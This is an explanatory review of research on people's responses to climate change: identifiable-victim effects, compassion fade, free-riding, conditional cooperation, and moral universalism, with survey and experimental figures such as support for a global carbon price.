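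To keep differences in wording from affecting the results, Hart and colleagues described one girl, Rokia, and "girls across the East African country of Kenya" in almost identical terms. They showed each of 1,085 Americans one of the two descriptions, with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. Whether people read about Rokia or the larger group had no significant effect on their feelings, the amount they would donate, their willingness to volunteer or their support for government aid. The pictures had no significant effect either. Another experiment, with 924 Americans, found no difference between appeals about one poor single mother, five or millions.

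### How defenders reply

Most of these replications did not ask people to give away money they already had. Hart and colleagues asked how much participants would donate if they won $50 in a draw. People may feel less sympathy when they aren't making a real gift, and participants at home are easier to distract than those in a laboratory. The replication of Kogut and Ritov also limited gifts to $5, and 36 percent of one group gave the maximum, which left little room for naming a child to increase donations.

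Imaginary money does not obviously explain the failures, though. In Västfjäll and colleagues' experiments, the gap between one child and two was larger for imaginary gifts (11.4 kronor) than for real ones (3.0). Hart and colleagues also cite a study by Lesner and Rasmussen, who sent out real fundraising letters and found no difference between those about an identifiable victim and those with statistics. Hart and colleagues' own samples could have missed an effect as small as *r* = .05, but an effect that small would explain little about the response to climate change.

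Another defence, that the effect appears only under certain conditions, does not easily explain why Hart and colleagues found no effect with Rokia's name and photograph. The 2016 meta-analysis found the effect more reliable when the victim was a single photographed child in poverty who bore little responsibility for her situation, and Rokia is such a child.

The best evidence that people respond more to one named victim includes real behaviour. In the experiments reported in *Giving farm animals a name and a face*, people signed a real petition more often when it was to save a calf called Lucky than when it was to save calves in general. They also gave more real money to a single identified animal than to unidentified ones. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people give less help to larger groups, a pattern called compassion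 fade. It does not show that a name makes a difference.

Identifying a victim may affect people's feelings more than their donations. In several experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), a child's picture or story made people more emotional but did not increase the amount they were willing to donate.

Even if compassion does not fade, people may be insensitive to numbers. The Americans who offered about $3 whether the appeal was for one child or eight were offering about 38 cents for each of the eight. Since $500,000 would have saved either the one child or all eight, the larger group had a stronger claim. Giving the same amount is sometimes reasonable, because a $5 gift to famine relief buys the same amount of food whether three million or 11 million people are hungry. But a person deciding how strict climate policy should be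 has good reason to care how many deaths it would prevent.

### Storks, polar bears and pandas

Studies of environmental harm have found similar insensitivity to the number of victims. In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013) describe a 1993 survey in which people were willing to pay about the same to protect migrating birds whether 2,000 or 200,000 were at risk. They then ran three experiments with American students to test whether compassion for animals fades as the number of animals grows.

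In the only experiment with real money, 171 students each earned $5 and could give some of it to panda conservation. The letter described one, two or eight pandas, all with names and photographs. The students then said whether they considered themselves environmentalists.

| Pandas in the letter | Average gift, non-environmentalists | Average gift, environmentalists |
|---|---|---|
| One | $3.50 | $2.50 |
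| Two | $2.83 | $3.30 |
| Eight | $2.25 | $2.93 |

Gifts from non-environmentalists fell steadily as the number of pandas rose, while those from environmentalists showed no significant pattern. The same difference appeared in the other experiments, which used imaginary gifts. Non-environmentalists offered $6.21 of an imaginary $10 to one named polar bear and $4.64 to polar bears in general, while environmentalists offered about $7 in both cases. Non-environmentalists also offered less to build 450 breeding platforms for storks if the population was 25,000 ($9.49) than if it was 1,100 ($14.46), although the platforms would do the same good in either case.

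Markowitz and colleagues suggest that environmentalists have already thought about the scale of the problem, while other people rely more on their immediate reaction. If so, presenting a single victim might help most with the people who are hardest for climate campaigns to reach.

The panda experiment is weak support for this. It had fewer than 30 students in each group, and the number of pandas made no significant difference to donations across all students. The students also described themselves only after deciding what to give, so those who had kept the money may have been less inclined to call themselves environmentalists. Environmentalists gave less than other students to a single panda, which their greater commitment does not easily explain. People may also respond differently to flooded families than to animals.

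For climate policy, many victims may even be more persuasive than one. In a 2011 experiment that Hart and colleagues describe, people supported climate policies more after reading about the risks to many polar bears than after reading about the risks to one, although they were no more willing to change their own habits. Shanto Iyengar similarly found that Americans supported welfare more after seeing statistics about poverty than after seeing a story about one poor person. Such stories can lead people to hold the individual responsible. Hart and colleagues' own experiments found no such difference in policy support, so the evidence is mixed here too.

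### Taking a flood victim's perspective

Some researchers think people need to imagine a victim's experience, not just learn a name. Koessler, Heinz and Engel (2023), in *Perspective-taking with affected others to promote climate change mitigation*, tested this on 557 Germans, using the flood interview described earlier with either Paul Weber in Germany or Samudra Sudarshan in India. They told half the participants to concentrate on the man's thoughts and feelings, then write him a letter as a friend. The others had to stay objective and write a neutral report as a journalist.

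People who took the victim's perspective were no more likely to donate to the carbon-offset charity or leave an email address for the climate petition, and no more supportive of climate policies. None of the differences came close to statistical significance, and the results were similar for the German and the Indian victim.

The exercise made participants care more about the man's wellbeing, wherever he lived, and feel closer to him if he lived in Germany. As with the pictures of children, these stronger feelings did not lead to more help.

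Both groups read about a named victim, so the experiment cannot show what a name adds. Writing a news report may have drawn the "objective" group into the man's story and narrowed the gap between the groups. Koessler and colleagues collected the data in April 2020, during the first peak of the COVID-19 pandemic, when participants may have had little attention left for a flood victim. A small pretest had given more favourable results.

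Participants who were generally more sympathetic to others did more on all three measures. This doesn't mean that their sympathy caused them to act, or that a short exercise can make other people equally sympathetic.

### What a named victim could change

Cutting emissions mostly protects people from future harm, and nobody knows yet who those people are. A carbon offset, for example, cannot repair Samudra Sudarshan's house. This matters because, in earlier research that Hart and colleagues cite, an identified victim attracted more help when the money went to that victim rather than to the victim's group. Save the Children could tell donors that their money would go to Rokia, but a campaign for a carbon tax cannot promise to help any particular person.

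A named victim is more useful in an appeal for disaster relief, or for flood defences in a particular village, because a donation could help the people in the photograph. Even then, the large studies suggest that a charity should expect at most a small gain in donations. The photograph may make donors more sympathetic, and a rare image such as that of Alan Kurdi may draw attention to a crisis that people had ignored. But if a lack of names were a main reason the Ohio household refuses to pay for flood defences abroad, a letter about one family in Sindh should often change its mind, and the larger experiments give little reason to expect that.

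## How much of the weak response is self-interest?

Whoever cuts emissions pays the full cost, while the benefit spreads over the whole world and many generations. On the self-interest account, this is why people in rich countries respond weakly. Economists use the term free-riding for enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

### One country's sums

Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries that suffer climate damage equally, and each tonne of carbon dioxide does $45 of damage worldwide. One country can cut 100 million tonnes at $20 a tonne. The cut costs it $2 billion and prevents $4.5 billion of damage, but only $450 million of that damage would have fallen on the country itself. It therefore loses $1.55 billion, while the world as a whole gains $2.5 billion. The table shows how the country's gain or loss depends on what the other nine do.

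| | The other nine do nothing | The other nine make the same cut |
|---|---|---|
| This country cuts | −$1.55 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| This country does nothing | 0 | +$4.05 billion |

Doing nothing leaves the country $1.55 billion better off in both columns. If all ten countries reason this way, none cuts emissions, and each misses a gain of $2.5 billion. The incentive to cut emissions is even weaker for one person. In a country of 50 million people, a driver who spends $20 to avoid a tonne of emissions gets back less than a ten-millionth of a dollar.

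Real countries differ in how much they emit and how much of the damage they suffer. China produced 23 percent of the world's net emissions and the United States 12 percent when Keohane and Victor (2016) pointed out, in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, that no small group of countries could readily solve the problem. Burke and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent of the damage from US emissions falls in the United States. If a tonne does $45 of damage in total, the US share is $13.50, so even a purely selfish United States would make every cut that cost less than that. Self-interest would therefore lead countries to do too little, but not necessarily nothing.

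Free-riding also explains refusing to donate to a climate charity better than it explains opposing a national carbon tax. A single donation changes almost nothing, but the tax would make everyone else in the country pay too.

### Is the conflict between countries or within them?

Some political scientists doubt that free-riding between countries explains much of the weak response. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with policymakers and other elites. They reasoned that if fear of free-riders were the main obstacle, governments would match one another's policies and would do little without a treaty restraining them. They found little support for either prediction.

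Their alternative is distributive conflict, a fight within each country over who pays. Under a carbon tax, a coal miner may lose his job while a wind turbine maker gets more orders. On this view, a government's climate policy depends on which of them has more political power, and much less on what other governments do.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of free-riding do not imply either prediction, so the test is not evidence for or against them. The sums above help show why. The country in the table loses $1.55 billion by cutting emissions whether or not the others cut, so it has no reason to match them. And a country that suffers 30 percent of the damage would make its cheapest cuts without any treaty. The reply defends the theory against this test, but it does not show that free-riding holds countries back.

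Another common prediction is that countries do less when others do more, because they can benefit from the others' efforts. Melnick, a political scientist at New York University, challenges that prediction too in a working paper on how countries influence one another's climate policies.

Both accounts involve self-interest, since the miner who votes against a carbon tax and the country that waits for others to act are both protecting themselves. But if distributive conflict matters more, people's views should depend on whether they expect a policy to hurt them or others in their country, which a survey can test.

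### What predicts support for climate policies

Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Climate Change*, surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries, 12 of them high-income, between March 2021 and March 2022. The 20 countries together produce 72 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. At least three-quarters of respondents in each country agreed that climate change is an important problem.

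Agreement on policies was much lower. In the high-income countries, 58 percent supported a green infrastructure programme, 43 percent a ban on combustion-engine cars, and 37 percent a carbon tax that returned the money to everyone in equal payments. Support for a carbon tax rose to 63 percent when the money went to environmental infrastructure. Across all the policies, about a third of respondents were neither for nor against.

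The researchers then asked which beliefs distinguished supporters of the three main policies from opponents. Personal characteristics such as income, education, politics and car use accounted for 17 percent of the variation in support. Adding beliefs raised that to 70 percent. The table shows the beliefs that accounted for the most variation.

| Belief | Share of the variation in support |
|---|---|
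| My own household would lose from the policies | 14.5 percent |
| The policies would reduce emissions | 14.0 percent |
| The policies would reduce pollution | 10.1 percent |
| Low-income earners would lose from the policies | 8.3 percent |
| The policies would be good for the economy | 4.4 percent |
| I worry about the consequences of climate change | 4.2 percent |
| I will suffer from climate change | 4.0 percent |

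Dechezleprêtre and colleagues group these into three main influences: whether a policy works (24 percent), the cost to one's own household (15 percent) and the cost to poor households (8 percent). Effectiveness leads only because it combines two questions. One of them, about pollution, is not purely about the public good, because a respondent who expects less pollution may be thinking of the air in her own street.

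The figures describe differences between people, so a cause that affects everyone equally would not show up in them. If all respondents were equally reluctant to pay, self-interest could lower support everywhere without explaining any of the variation. The same reasoning applies to worry about climate change, which most respondents shared. Worry predicted little about their views on policy but was more closely related to their willingness to change their own habits.

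People may also dislike a policy first and then say it would not work. To test this, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues took a separate sample of 1,000 Americans and paid some of them for correct answers about climate change and the policies. The payments hardly changed the answers or the link between people's beliefs and their support for the policies. This makes deliberate excuses less likely, but people can still sincerely believe what suits them.

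### Videos about policies and videos about harm

The same survey included an experiment in which some respondents watched a two- to three-minute video about the effects of climate change in their own country, such as heatwaves, forest fires and flooding from rising seas. Others watched a five-minute video about how the three policies work, including their drawbacks. A third group watched both, and a control group watched neither.

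The video about policies increased support for the carbon tax with cash payments in every country except Mexico. The average increase was 27 percent relative to the control group. In Germany it was 55 percent, which would raise support from 27 percent of respondents to about 42 percent. The video had a smaller effect on support for the car ban, and the smallest on support for green infrastructure, which was already popular.

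The video about harm barely changed support for any of the policies, but it made people more willing to sign a petition, adopt climate-friendly habits and, if they won a $100 prize, donate to a project against deforestation. The video about policies did not increase these actions. People who saw both videos were the most supportive of the policies.

It is easy to misjudge who gains from a carbon tax when the revenue is returned in equal payments. Suppose the average adult in a country causes 10 tonnes of emissions a year and the tax is $45 a tonne, so everyone receives $450. A pensioner who causes 6 tonnes pays $270 and has a net gain of $180, while a frequent flyer who causes 20 tonnes pays $900 and has a net loss of $450. Poorer people usually cause fewer emissions, so most of them gain. Yet only a fifth of respondents in the high-income countries thought their own household would gain.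 Across all 20 countries, 47 percent of respondents who watched the video thought low-income earners would gain, compared with 30 percent of the control group.

Some of the apparent self-interest therefore comes from people miscalculating how policies would affect their finances, and correcting the mistake increases support. The video changed several beliefs at once, though, so the experiment cannot show whether viewers were reassured about their own bills, the poor or the climate. Respondents also gave their views in the same sitting. Support for policies unrelated to the video, such as compulsory insulation, did not rise, so respondents were not simply agreeing with everything green.

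### Who would give 1 percent of their income?

*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries, conducted through the 2021/2022 Gallup World Poll. The survey asked whether they would contribute 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine percent said yes, 6 percent would give a smaller share, and 26 percent would give nothing.

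One percent of an $80,000 household income is about $67 a month, more than three times what the charity asked of the household in Ohio. The question was hypothetical, but in a separate American sample, people who said they would give 1 percent donated 43 percent more real money to a climate charity than those who said they would not.

In the richest fifth of countries, 62 percent of people would give 1 percent of their income, compared with 78 percent in the poorest fifth. The correlation between willingness to give and income per person (on a logarithmic scale) is −0.47, so income accounts for about 22 percent of the variation between countries. People in hotter and more vulnerable countries are also more willing to give.

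This pattern partly fits self-interest, because people in poorer and hotter countries have more to lose from warming. Andre and colleagues also suggest that people in rich countries expect to have to change their lives more, because their economies depend more on fossil fuels. The interview method may matter too, since interviewers mostly telephoned people in high-income countries and visited them in low-income ones, and it may be harder to refuse someone at the door. Still, a clear majority in the richest countries said they would pay, although no contributor could expect to gain as much from the resulting reduction in warming as she paid.

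The same respondents guessed how many out of 100 people in their country would give 1 percent. The average guess was 43, but 69 said they would. People underestimated their compatriots' stated willingness in all 125 countries, though by less in richer ones. Their guesses may not be too low for actual giving, because the question was how many others *would* give, and many of those who told the interviewer yes would presumably not pay.

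### Paying if others pay

The misjudgement matters if people base what they give on what they expect others to give. Researchers call such people conditional cooperators, and study them with public goods games. Suppose four players have $10 each and can each put any amount into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally among them. Each dollar in the pot returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it, so a selfish player gives nothing, whatever the others do. But if everyone gives everything, each ends up with $20.

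A conditional cooperator gives generously if she expects the others to, and little if she expects them to hold back. Most people behave this way, according to *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026), a review of 165 studies. Four conditional cooperators who expect little from one another will give almost nothing, just like four selfish players. Carattini et al. (2017) surveyed the evidence on climate cooperation and concluded that some people seem to be conditional cooperators on global problems too, and that it helps when they can see what others are doing.

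Andre and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey. For each additional person out of 100 whom respondents expected to contribute, they were 0.46 percentage points more likely to say they would contribute. Someone who expected 60 out of 100 to contribute was about 9 points more likely to say yes than someone who expected 40. But people often assume that others are like themselves, so a generous person may expect generosity *because* she is generous. An experiment that changed people's expectations could test whether those expectations affect their willingness to contribute. Some messages try to correct people's misjudgement of how many others would contribute.

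Games are an imperfect guide to climate policy. Martin and colleagues note that players usually start without a history, whereas people facing climate change know that the world has so far done too little. Most games also ask players to give money, while cutting emissions often means giving up something pleasant, such as a flight. Two studies suggest that people's generosity in a game may be a poor predictor of their donations of carbon credits.

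### What rich players do

Everyone started with the same amount of money in the collective-risk game described earlier. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) made some players richer than others. They had 240 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play in groups of six with the usual target of 120 euros. Groups that missed it had a 50 percent chance of losing everything.

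The computer made the choices in the first three of the ten rounds, to imitate countries that grew rich by emitting. In the unequal groups, it took 12 euros from each of three players and nothing from the others, leaving the poor players with 28 euros and the rich with 40. All six then chose for themselves. In some groups, players could also announce how much they planned to give, but these announcements weren't binding.

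| Groups that reached the target | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With ten groups in each condition, these differences are uncertain. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 5 and 2 about a third of the time.

The behaviour of the rich players is more informative. In unequal groups that succeeded, they gave more in the later rounds until rich and poor had each contributed about 20 euros over the whole game. In groups that failed, the rich gave 12.83 euros on average and the poor 18.17. The difference appeared in the first round with a free choice, when rich players gave 3.17 euros in groups that went on to succeed and 2.06 euros in groups that failed. When the researchers asked whether the rich should have contributed more in the free-choice rounds, 90 percent of the poor players agreed,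 but only 62 percent of the rich.

Financial self-interest does not fully explain the rich players' reluctance. If all six gave 2 euros in each remaining round, the group would reach the target and a rich player would keep 26 euros, compared with an expected 20 if nobody gave. For a poor player, both figures were 14 euros. The poor therefore had no financial reason to help unless the rich gave more than the poor did, which the rich could afford.

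In another experiment, with 57 groups, rich players had twice as much to spend and twice as much to lose as poor players. Every all-rich group reached the target, as did about 60 percent of the mixed groups, but no all-poor group did. When the researchers added a halfway target, with possible losses for missing it, rich players gave more in mixed groups than in all-rich groups, making up for what the poor players could not pay.

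In both games the rich had the most to lose, which is true of climate change only if losses are counted in dollars. When other researchers combined unequal wealth with a greater risk for the poorer players, cooperation collapsed, because the rich contributed proportionally less when they were less at risk. This game is probably the closest of the three to climate change, and it most strongly supports the self-interest explanation.

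### Do other countries' efforts matter?

Governments often say they will do more if others do too. If the public thought the same way, support for climate policy at home would depend on action abroad. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked people in the United States and 25 other countries about this, and found little support for making limits on fossil fuels conditional on other countries doing the same.

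Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three survey experiments in ten high-emitting countries. A foreign government's unconditional pledge increased support for ambitious policy in other countries, but an offer to act if others acted did not. In most of these countries, people wanted a conditional part in their own country's pledge only if the unconditional part was already at least the average effort needed to prevent dangerous warming.

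Other countries' efforts therefore affect public support, but people do not seem to insist that those efforts match their own country's. This does not fit well with the idea that most people are conditional cooperators. Perhaps they judge fairness mainly among the people around them. In the survey by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 61 percent of respondents in high-income countries said it would matter a lot or a great deal to their own habits whether the well-off changed theirs. Forty-nine percent said the same about their country adopting ambitious policies.

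### Selfishness or distrust?

A selfish household (a high *k* in the Ohio model) and a distrustful one (a low *s*) may both refuse to pay for flood defences. If they were guaranteed that the scheme would work and that everyone else would pay, the distrustful household would contribute, while the selfish one would let the others pay.

The evidence suggests that distrust is a more common obstacle than self-interest, though self-interest clearly plays a part. Doubts about whether policies work accounted for more of the variation in support than fears about household bills. Of the 20 groups that could make free, non-binding pledges, 13 reached the target, compared with 7 of the 20 that could not. *What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?* (Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni, 2025), a review of research on inaction, also explains it through people's beliefs about what others do and what others expect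 of them. The voting game in which groups preserved a shared pool for later players fits this explanation too, since most players held back once a vote had restrained the greedy minority.

But distrust is a more respectable reason than selfishness, and people may give it to a researcher, or to themselves, when they just don't want to pay. Doubting a policy also differs from distrusting other people, since someone may trust her neighbours completely and still think that a car ban would do little for the climate. The studies that measured real sacrifices involved small sums, and a guarantee that everyone else would pay might persuade most households to pay 20 dollars a month but far fewer to pay 200.

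## Does moral concern stop at the national border?

A household that would pay for flood defences in its own state, but not for equally effective ones in Pakistan, may care less about foreigners. A selfish or distrustful household might refuse to pay for them anywhere. In psychology, a person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests that person thinks matter morally. Moral universalism means giving strangers and foreigners the same moral weight as one's own group, and parochialism means favouring one's own group.

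Most people in rich countries seem to favour their compatriots, but usually by a modest margin, and many say they support policies that would send money abroad at their own expense. It is less clear how much of that support would survive an election campaign.

### Measuring the moral circle

In the Moral Expansiveness Scale, people sort others into zones, from an inner circle of those whose welfare they feel personally responsible for (scored 3) to those outside the moral boundary (scored 0). Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, gave 301 Chinese adults a version with 18 kinds of people. Those who identified more strongly with people everywhere tended to distinguish less between close and distant targets (*r* = −0.37).

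Someone sorting people into circles of concern can put all of humanity in the inner circle without giving anything up, but dividing a fixed sum forces a choice. For *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to imagine that they had to give away $1,000 and could keep none of it. In one question, respondents split the money between a random stranger from their own country and a random stranger from anywhere in the world, assuming that both had the same living standard. In others, they split it between a stranger from their own country and a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background.

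The question about foreigners comes close to measuring *w*, the weight a person gives to harm abroad relative to the same harm at home in the model of the Ohio household. Respondents can't keep any of the money, so selfishness (*k*) doesn't affect their answers, and there is no scheme to distrust (*s*). Under a standard assumption about how the value of extra money falls as someone receives more, *w* is the foreigner's share divided by the compatriot's.

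| To the compatriot | To the foreigner | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $500 | 1 |
| $600 | $400 | 0.67 |
| $800 | $200 | 0.25 |
| $1,000 | $0 | 0 |

In a survey that asked people to split money between a closer and a more distant person, half of all splits were equal, and 15 percent gave everything to the closer person. About 26 percent of people split the money equally every time. Favouritism was relatively large when the choice was between a compatriot and a foreigner. Across all the questions, the average share given to the more distant person ranged from about 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia. People in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less inclined to treat close and distant people equally, and the rich West did not stand out.

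Some of the apparent favouritism may come from the wording. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, criticise an earlier version of the task, which told people to assume that both recipients had the same income. A dollar buys more in Ethiopia than in the United States. If it buys twice as much, someone who wants both people to benefit equally will give $667 of $1,000 to the American and $333 to the Ethiopian, and will look parochial. Cappelen and colleagues' instruction about living standards only partly solves this problem, because the gift could still buy more abroad. But telephone respondents may split the money equally to make a good impression, which would make them look more universalist than they are.

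### Cooperating with foreigners

Economic games show a similar mild preference. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player started with 10 units of money, and every unit given to the partner doubled in value. Two players who gave everything would end up with 20 units each, compared with 10 each if both gave nothing, but each player would do best individually by keeping everything. Participants made 12 such decisions, each with a new partner from their own country, another country or an unknown one.

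People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average effect was small (*d* = 0.22). It was 0.40 in Canada, 0.23 in the United States, 0.20 in Germany and 0.15 in Sweden. Individuals within a country differed from one another far more than countries did. A country's institutions and religious traditions did not predict how much its people favoured compatriots.

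The researchers attribute the gap to a wish to favour one's own group rather than to disadvantage foreigners. Trust may also explain part of it. Participants expected more generosity from compatriots, and those who expected more tended to give them more. A player who gives only to partners who seem likely to give back could give foreigners less while caring about both groups equally.

Most participants played for imaginary money. In Brazil, India and Poland, Romano and colleagues paid a random half real money, and neither overall generosity nor the preference for compatriots changed significantly.

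### Do universalists worry more about the climate?

Universalist values are weakly associated with stronger beliefs about climate change in Europe. Welsch (2022), in *What shapes cognitions of climate change in Europe?*, analysed 2016 survey answers from about 30,000 people in 23 countries. Respondents rated, on a six-step scale, how much they resembled a person who thinks everyone in the world should be treated equally. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how bad the effects of climate change would be for people across the world.

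Among people without a degree, those at the top of the equality scale rated the effects about 0.95 points worse than those at the bottom, after adjusting for politics, age, income and other factors. That is about as large as the gap between the far left and the far right (0.9 points). But all the factors together explained only about 5 percent of the variation, so most of the disagreement has other sources.

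People who valued obedience and tradition thought the effects would be less bad, but those who held another parochial value, loyalty to friends and people close to them, thought they would be worse. Loyalty can also coexist with wider concern. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, 119 effective altruists (who try to give wherever a donation does most good) and 176 ordinary adults. Both groups of altruists had wider moral circles than the ordinary adults, but in all three groups, people who valued group loyalty more were also more inclined to help others impartially.

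For *Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology*, Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2022) surveyed about 11,000 people in the United States, Australia, France, Germany and Sweden. Those who split $100 more evenly between members of their own group and strangers wanted more spending on foreign aid and the environment, and less on the military and border control. How evenly people split the money, a measure of universalism, predicted these views substantially better than income, wealth or education did.

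### A carbon price that pays everyone

If moral concern stopped at the border, we would expect people in rich countries to reject a policy that makes them poorer for the benefit of people elsewhere. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, tested this with a policy called the Global Climate Scheme. It would cap global emissions at a level that keeps warming below 2°C, auction permits to polluting companies, and divide the revenue equally among all the world's adults.

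Companies would pass the cost on in higher prices, so people who cause high emissions would lose money and people who cause low emissions would gain. A later survey, *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025), assumed a price of $95 per tonne of carbon dioxide and a payment of $35 a month. It estimated the average American's net loss at $90 a month, which implies about $125 a month in higher prices. Someone in a poor country who causes one tonne of emissions a year would pay $95 and receive $420. The average American would therefore lose more than four times the $20 a month that the charity asked of the Ohio household.

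Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch drew partly on the 20-country survey that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used to study national policies. In the high-income countries, 84 percent of those with an opinion supported dividing a global carbon budget among countries, but only 49 percent supported a global carbon tax that funded equal payments to everyone. The gap may exist because the tax question explicitly stated the costs, although people may also prefer limits to taxes.

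In 2023 the researchers surveyed another 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. They chose these countries because support for such policies had been lower there than in other large rich countries. They explained the scheme, tested whether respondents understood that a typical person in their country would lose money, and gave them the correct answer. Seventy-six percent of the Europeans and 54 percent of the Americans still supported it. In the United States, 74 percent of Biden voters and 26 percent of Trump voters did.

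### Did they mean it?

Some respondents may have said yes to look good. Fabre and colleagues checked this with a list experiment, in which each person saw a short list of policies and reported how many they supported, but not which ones. The list included the climate scheme for a randomly chosen group, so the difference in the average count between that group and the others estimates the share of people who support the scheme. In the United States the difference was 0.524, which implies 52.4 percent support, compared with 54.2 percent when the researchers asked directly. In Europe the figures were 72.4 and 75.7 percent. Neither gap was statistically significant, so few people seem to have been hiding opposition. But a list experiment can't detect people who sincerely say yes without having thought about the cost.

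The researchers also asked whether people would sign a petition for the scheme, and said they would report the result to the office of the head of state or government. Support did not change significantly in the United States, but in Europe it fell by 7 percentage points to 69 percent. Support for a national redistribution plan also fell, by 4 points, so part of the drop probably reflects a general reluctance to sign petitions. The test is fairly weak, since nobody had to sign anything and the answers were anonymous.

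Choices between political programmes are a more demanding test of support for the scheme, because voters have to weigh it against other things they want. In one experiment, people chose between a progressive and a conservative programme, and the progressive one included the scheme for a random half of them. Including it did not significantly reduce support for the progressive programme in any of the five countries, and in France it raised support by 11 points. In another experiment, the researchers assembled programmes at random from policies on the economy, tax, climate and other subjects. In Britain, France and Germany, a programme with the scheme was 9 to 13 points more likely to win than one with no foreign policy. In Spain and the United States the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, even though the American version left out Republicans.

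The scheme looks most vulnerable to a hostile campaign. Support fell by 11 points when a random group of Americans read six arguments against it and three in favour before answering. About half of Americans still backed it, but a drop of that size would matter in a country where support starts just above 50 percent. European support could fall by the same amount and still be a clear majority.

### National or global benefits

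People could support the Global Climate Scheme without caring much about foreigners, because it would also protect them from climate change. When Fabre and colleagues asked people to write down what came to mind about the scheme, around a quarter mentioned the environment and about a tenth mentioned poverty. A study that isolates concern for foreigners has to change only who benefits.

In a donation lottery, survey respondents had a chance to win $100 and decided in advance how much of it to give to a person living in poverty. The recipient was randomly either a fellow citizen or someone in Africa, with equal odds. Europeans gave about the same amount in either case. Americans gave 3 percentage points less of the prize when the recipient was in Africa, a gap due entirely to people who had voted for Trump or had not voted.

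This is direct evidence that moral concern does not stop at the border, but it does not show that people are fully impartial. Only one person would win, so generosity cost each respondent a few cents on average. The African recipient was also probably much poorer, so the same gift would do more good. Someone who valued both recipients equally would have a reason to give more to the African recipient, so equal gifts may hide a mild preference for compatriots.

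Comparisons between national and global policies are harder to interpret. In Fabre's 2025 survey, 68 percent supported a national version of the climate scheme and 55 percent supported the global one. But the average person in a rich country would break even under the national scheme and lose money under the global one. The 13-point gap could reflect less concern for foreigners or concern about household bills, which also predict support for domestic policies.

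Enke and colleagues asked people how much they wanted to spend on equally efficient versions of the same kind of policy. Some versions helped local communities, for example by protecting local forests and rivers, and others had more widespread benefits, such as preventing global climate change. The usual gap between left and right shrank greatly or reversed when the benefits were local, and right-wing respondents were as likely as left-wing ones to support local environmental protection. The political divide over climate policy seems to be partly about who benefits. But local projects may also appeal more because people can see a cleaner river for themselves.

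### Whose interests do people defend?

Fabre's 2025 survey covered 12,001 people in 11 high-income countries: the United States, Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and seven in Europe. In most of them he asked which group people advocate for when they vote. Across the whole sample, the answers were:

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Themselves and their family | 17 percent |
| Their community, such as a region | 6 percent |
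| Fellow citizens | 32 percent |
| Humans | 22 percent |
| Sentient beings (humans and animals) | 23 percent |

Forty-five percent chose a universalist answer, with 50 percent doing so in Europe and 30 percent in Japan. People's answers to this question predicted their views on global policies better than their income, country or even vote did.

People who say they vote for humanity may still vote for lower taxes. Their generosity looked more modest when Fabre asked people to divide the revenue from a global wealth tax among five uses. On average, they gave 17.5 percent to education, healthcare and renewable energy in low-income countries, and 26 percent to education and healthcare at home. Only 13 percent of respondents gave nothing to low-income countries. Someone who cared equally about everyone would probably have sent nearly all the money to those countries, where it would do the most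 good.

Government policy implies a far lower weight than that. Fabre cites a 2005 calculation by Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, which found that the US government would have to value an American's welfare about 2,000 times as much as a foreigner's to justify giving so little aid. The ratio would be lower if much of the aid never reached the poor. But hardly any of the survey evidence suggests that the public has such an extreme preference.

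### Paying for climate protection abroad

Climate finance is money that developed countries provide to help developing ones cut emissions and cope with warming. In 2024, governments agreed to raise it to $300 billion a year by 2035, three times the previous goal. India and other developing countries had wanted $600 billion in grants. According to OECD figures that Fabre cites, only $26 billion a year comes as grants, and the rest is loans.

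An annual $300 billion would come to about $210 a year, or $18 a month, for each of the 1.4 billion people in high-income countries. In Fabre's survey, 68 percent of those with an opinion supported the new goal, including 61 percent in the United States. Support for a fund to help vulnerable countries cope with climate damage was 75 percent.

Fabre also asked how much of the money should come as grants. The median answer was $100 billion a year, almost four times the current amount, and 19 percent wanted at least $600 billion. These answers are less reliable than the support for the goal, because Fabre first told people what governments had agreed, which may have anchored their answers. The order of the options also affected the answers.

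Many people also accept the moral case for such payments. Ogunbode, Doran and colleagues (2024) surveyed 5,627 adults in 11 countries in 2022 for *Climate justice beliefs related to climate action and policy support around the world*. Sixty-three percent of respondents in the United States and 77 percent in the Netherlands agreed that the people least responsible for climate change suffer its worst effects. Fifty-nine and 73 percent, respectively, agreed that solving the problem requires redistributing resources from the wealthy to those who have less. The second statement does not mention other countries, so respondents could have been thinking of rich and poor people at home.

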